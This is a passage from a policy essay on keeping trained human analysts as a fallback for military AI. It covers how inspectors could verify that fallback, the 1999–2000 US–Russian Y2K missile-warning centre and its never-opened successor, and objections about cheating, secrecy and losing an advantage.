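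A human fallback gives inspectors better evidence than a pause in AI use. They can count the people on a shift, watch them analyse unlabelled images, and listen to them pass on the results by voice. The evidence also lasts longer, because a state can restart a model in minutes but needs months to train analysts. It is hard to fake as well, because the most reliable way to make 80 people pass as competent analysts is to train them.

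A state could still cheat. If it had five headquarters, it might train one good team and fly it to whichever was about to be inspected. Inspectors could counter this by choosing two headquarters on the same morning. They would also have to ensure that the staff were working without AI, for example by bringing the images on paper.

A greater problem is that honest inspections would expose weaknesses. An inspector who learns that a headquarters can handle only a tenth of its work by hand also learns how valuable an attack on its software would be. The inspector might also see which roads the staff plan to watch first, and so which they would leave unwatched. An agreement could limit what inspectors learn by setting the test in an invented country and reporting only whether the staff met an agreed standard. The neutron measurements worked similarly, because the inspectors needed the answer to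 one question and not the design of the warhead. But a failed test would still reveal a weakness, so a state would want to test itself privately before it let inspectors in.

### The centre of 1999–2000

The United States and Russia once protected themselves against a shared computer fault without inspecting each other's software. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared they would fail or produce nonsense when 1999 became 2000. Russia's warning system was in poor condition, and American officials worried that its screens might go blank or show missiles that didn't exist.

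Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share data on missile launches. Russia suspended cooperation on the Year 2000 computer problem in the spring of 1999, in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the two defence ministers signed an agreement that September. From late December until mid-January, about twenty Russian officers took turns sitting beside American officers at the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, on Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado. They watched launch data from American sensors and had a direct telephone line to Moscow. If a screen in Russia had shown an attack, its operators could have asked a Russian officer in Colorado what the American sensors had detected.

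The date change caused no false missile warning, so nobody knows whether the centre would have stopped a panic. American sensors did detect three short-range missiles that Russia fired at Chechnya around New Year's Eve. The centre's data came only from the American side, so in a real American attack Moscow would have had little reason to believe them. The data could help Russian officers resolve a doubt only in combination with their own sensors.

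In June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed a memorandum on a permanent successor, the Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. This time both countries would supply data, and their officers would work together around the clock. The two governments chose a building, but the centre never opened. The immediate obstacles were disputes over whether Russia could tax the American equipment and who would be liable for damage or injury during the work.

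These disputes don't fully explain the failure. In 2006 the two governments settled a similar quarrel about liability in a plutonium disposal programme, and in 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the centre, but it still didn't open. By then the two countries were at odds over American missile defences. The temporary centre had a deadline that nobody could postpone, whereas officials could keep putting off its successor without any visible consequence. That is probably the main reason the successor never opened, though the remaining disputes about tax and missile defence make it hard to be sure.

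AI failures can't be dated in advance, so governments would be just as tempted to delay a centre for them. It might be easier to use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow have each had since 1988, which exchange arms-control messages at any hour. They have fewer messages to exchange since New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Adding a standard message for AI errors would need no new building. China isn't part of this system and would need a separate arrangement.

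### Cheating, secrecy and lost advantage

Cheating matters much more for a joint pause than for an agreement to keep people trained to take over. During a joint pause, a state that secretly keeps its targeting software running can exploit a rival that has stopped. But if a state only pretends to keep trained analysts, it mostly harms itself, because it will have nobody to take over when its software fails. Missile warning is an exception, since a state's neighbours would also suffer if it mistook a false alarm for an attack.

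Secrecy is a stronger objection, and pass-or-fail tests answer only part of it. Armed forces hide how they work because an enemy could use the knowledge. But a government could reveal something less sensitive than its fallback share, such as the fact that it holds a yearly exercise with the AI off. It could let observers watch an hour of the exercise and keep the results secret. An hour of a staged exercise is weak evidence, but it would show that there are people to take over from the AI. Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures of this sort for now, because they reduce risk through openness and don't require the parties to agree on limits.

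Leading powers probably stay out of agreements because they fear losing an advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that policymakers may resist regulating their own forces for this reason. The fear is well founded for a joint pause, which can erase the stronger state's lead. This would happen if one state found 340 targets a day with AI and its rival found 100, but each could find only 30 by hand. The stronger state will agree only if it values calm more than its lead, which is more likely early in a crisis than in the middle of a war it's winning.

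The objection about falling behind is weaker against a duty to keep people who can take over, which costs extra salaries but doesn't restrict the software. Project Ploughshares quotes the researcher Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind", and the phrase fits this duty better than it fits a joint pause, because a force that can carry on when its network fails has an advantage over one that can't.

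A state can therefore justify a fallback whether or not its rivals have signed a treaty. A fallback would also make a joint pause easier to agree on, because the state would need less confidence in the other side.

Rivals might misread such preparations. During the Cold War, some American analysts saw the Soviet Union's civil-defence shelters as a sign that it was getting ready to fight a nuclear war. An army that trains to work without its networks could likewise seem to be planning to destroy everyone's networks. A government could reduce that suspicion by starting both the training and the observer visits with missile warning, since recognising false alarms helps to avoid a war but is of little use in starting one. It still couldn't find out on its own whether its rival had paused its AI, so hotlines and notices of error would be worth negotiating even if it had a good fallback.
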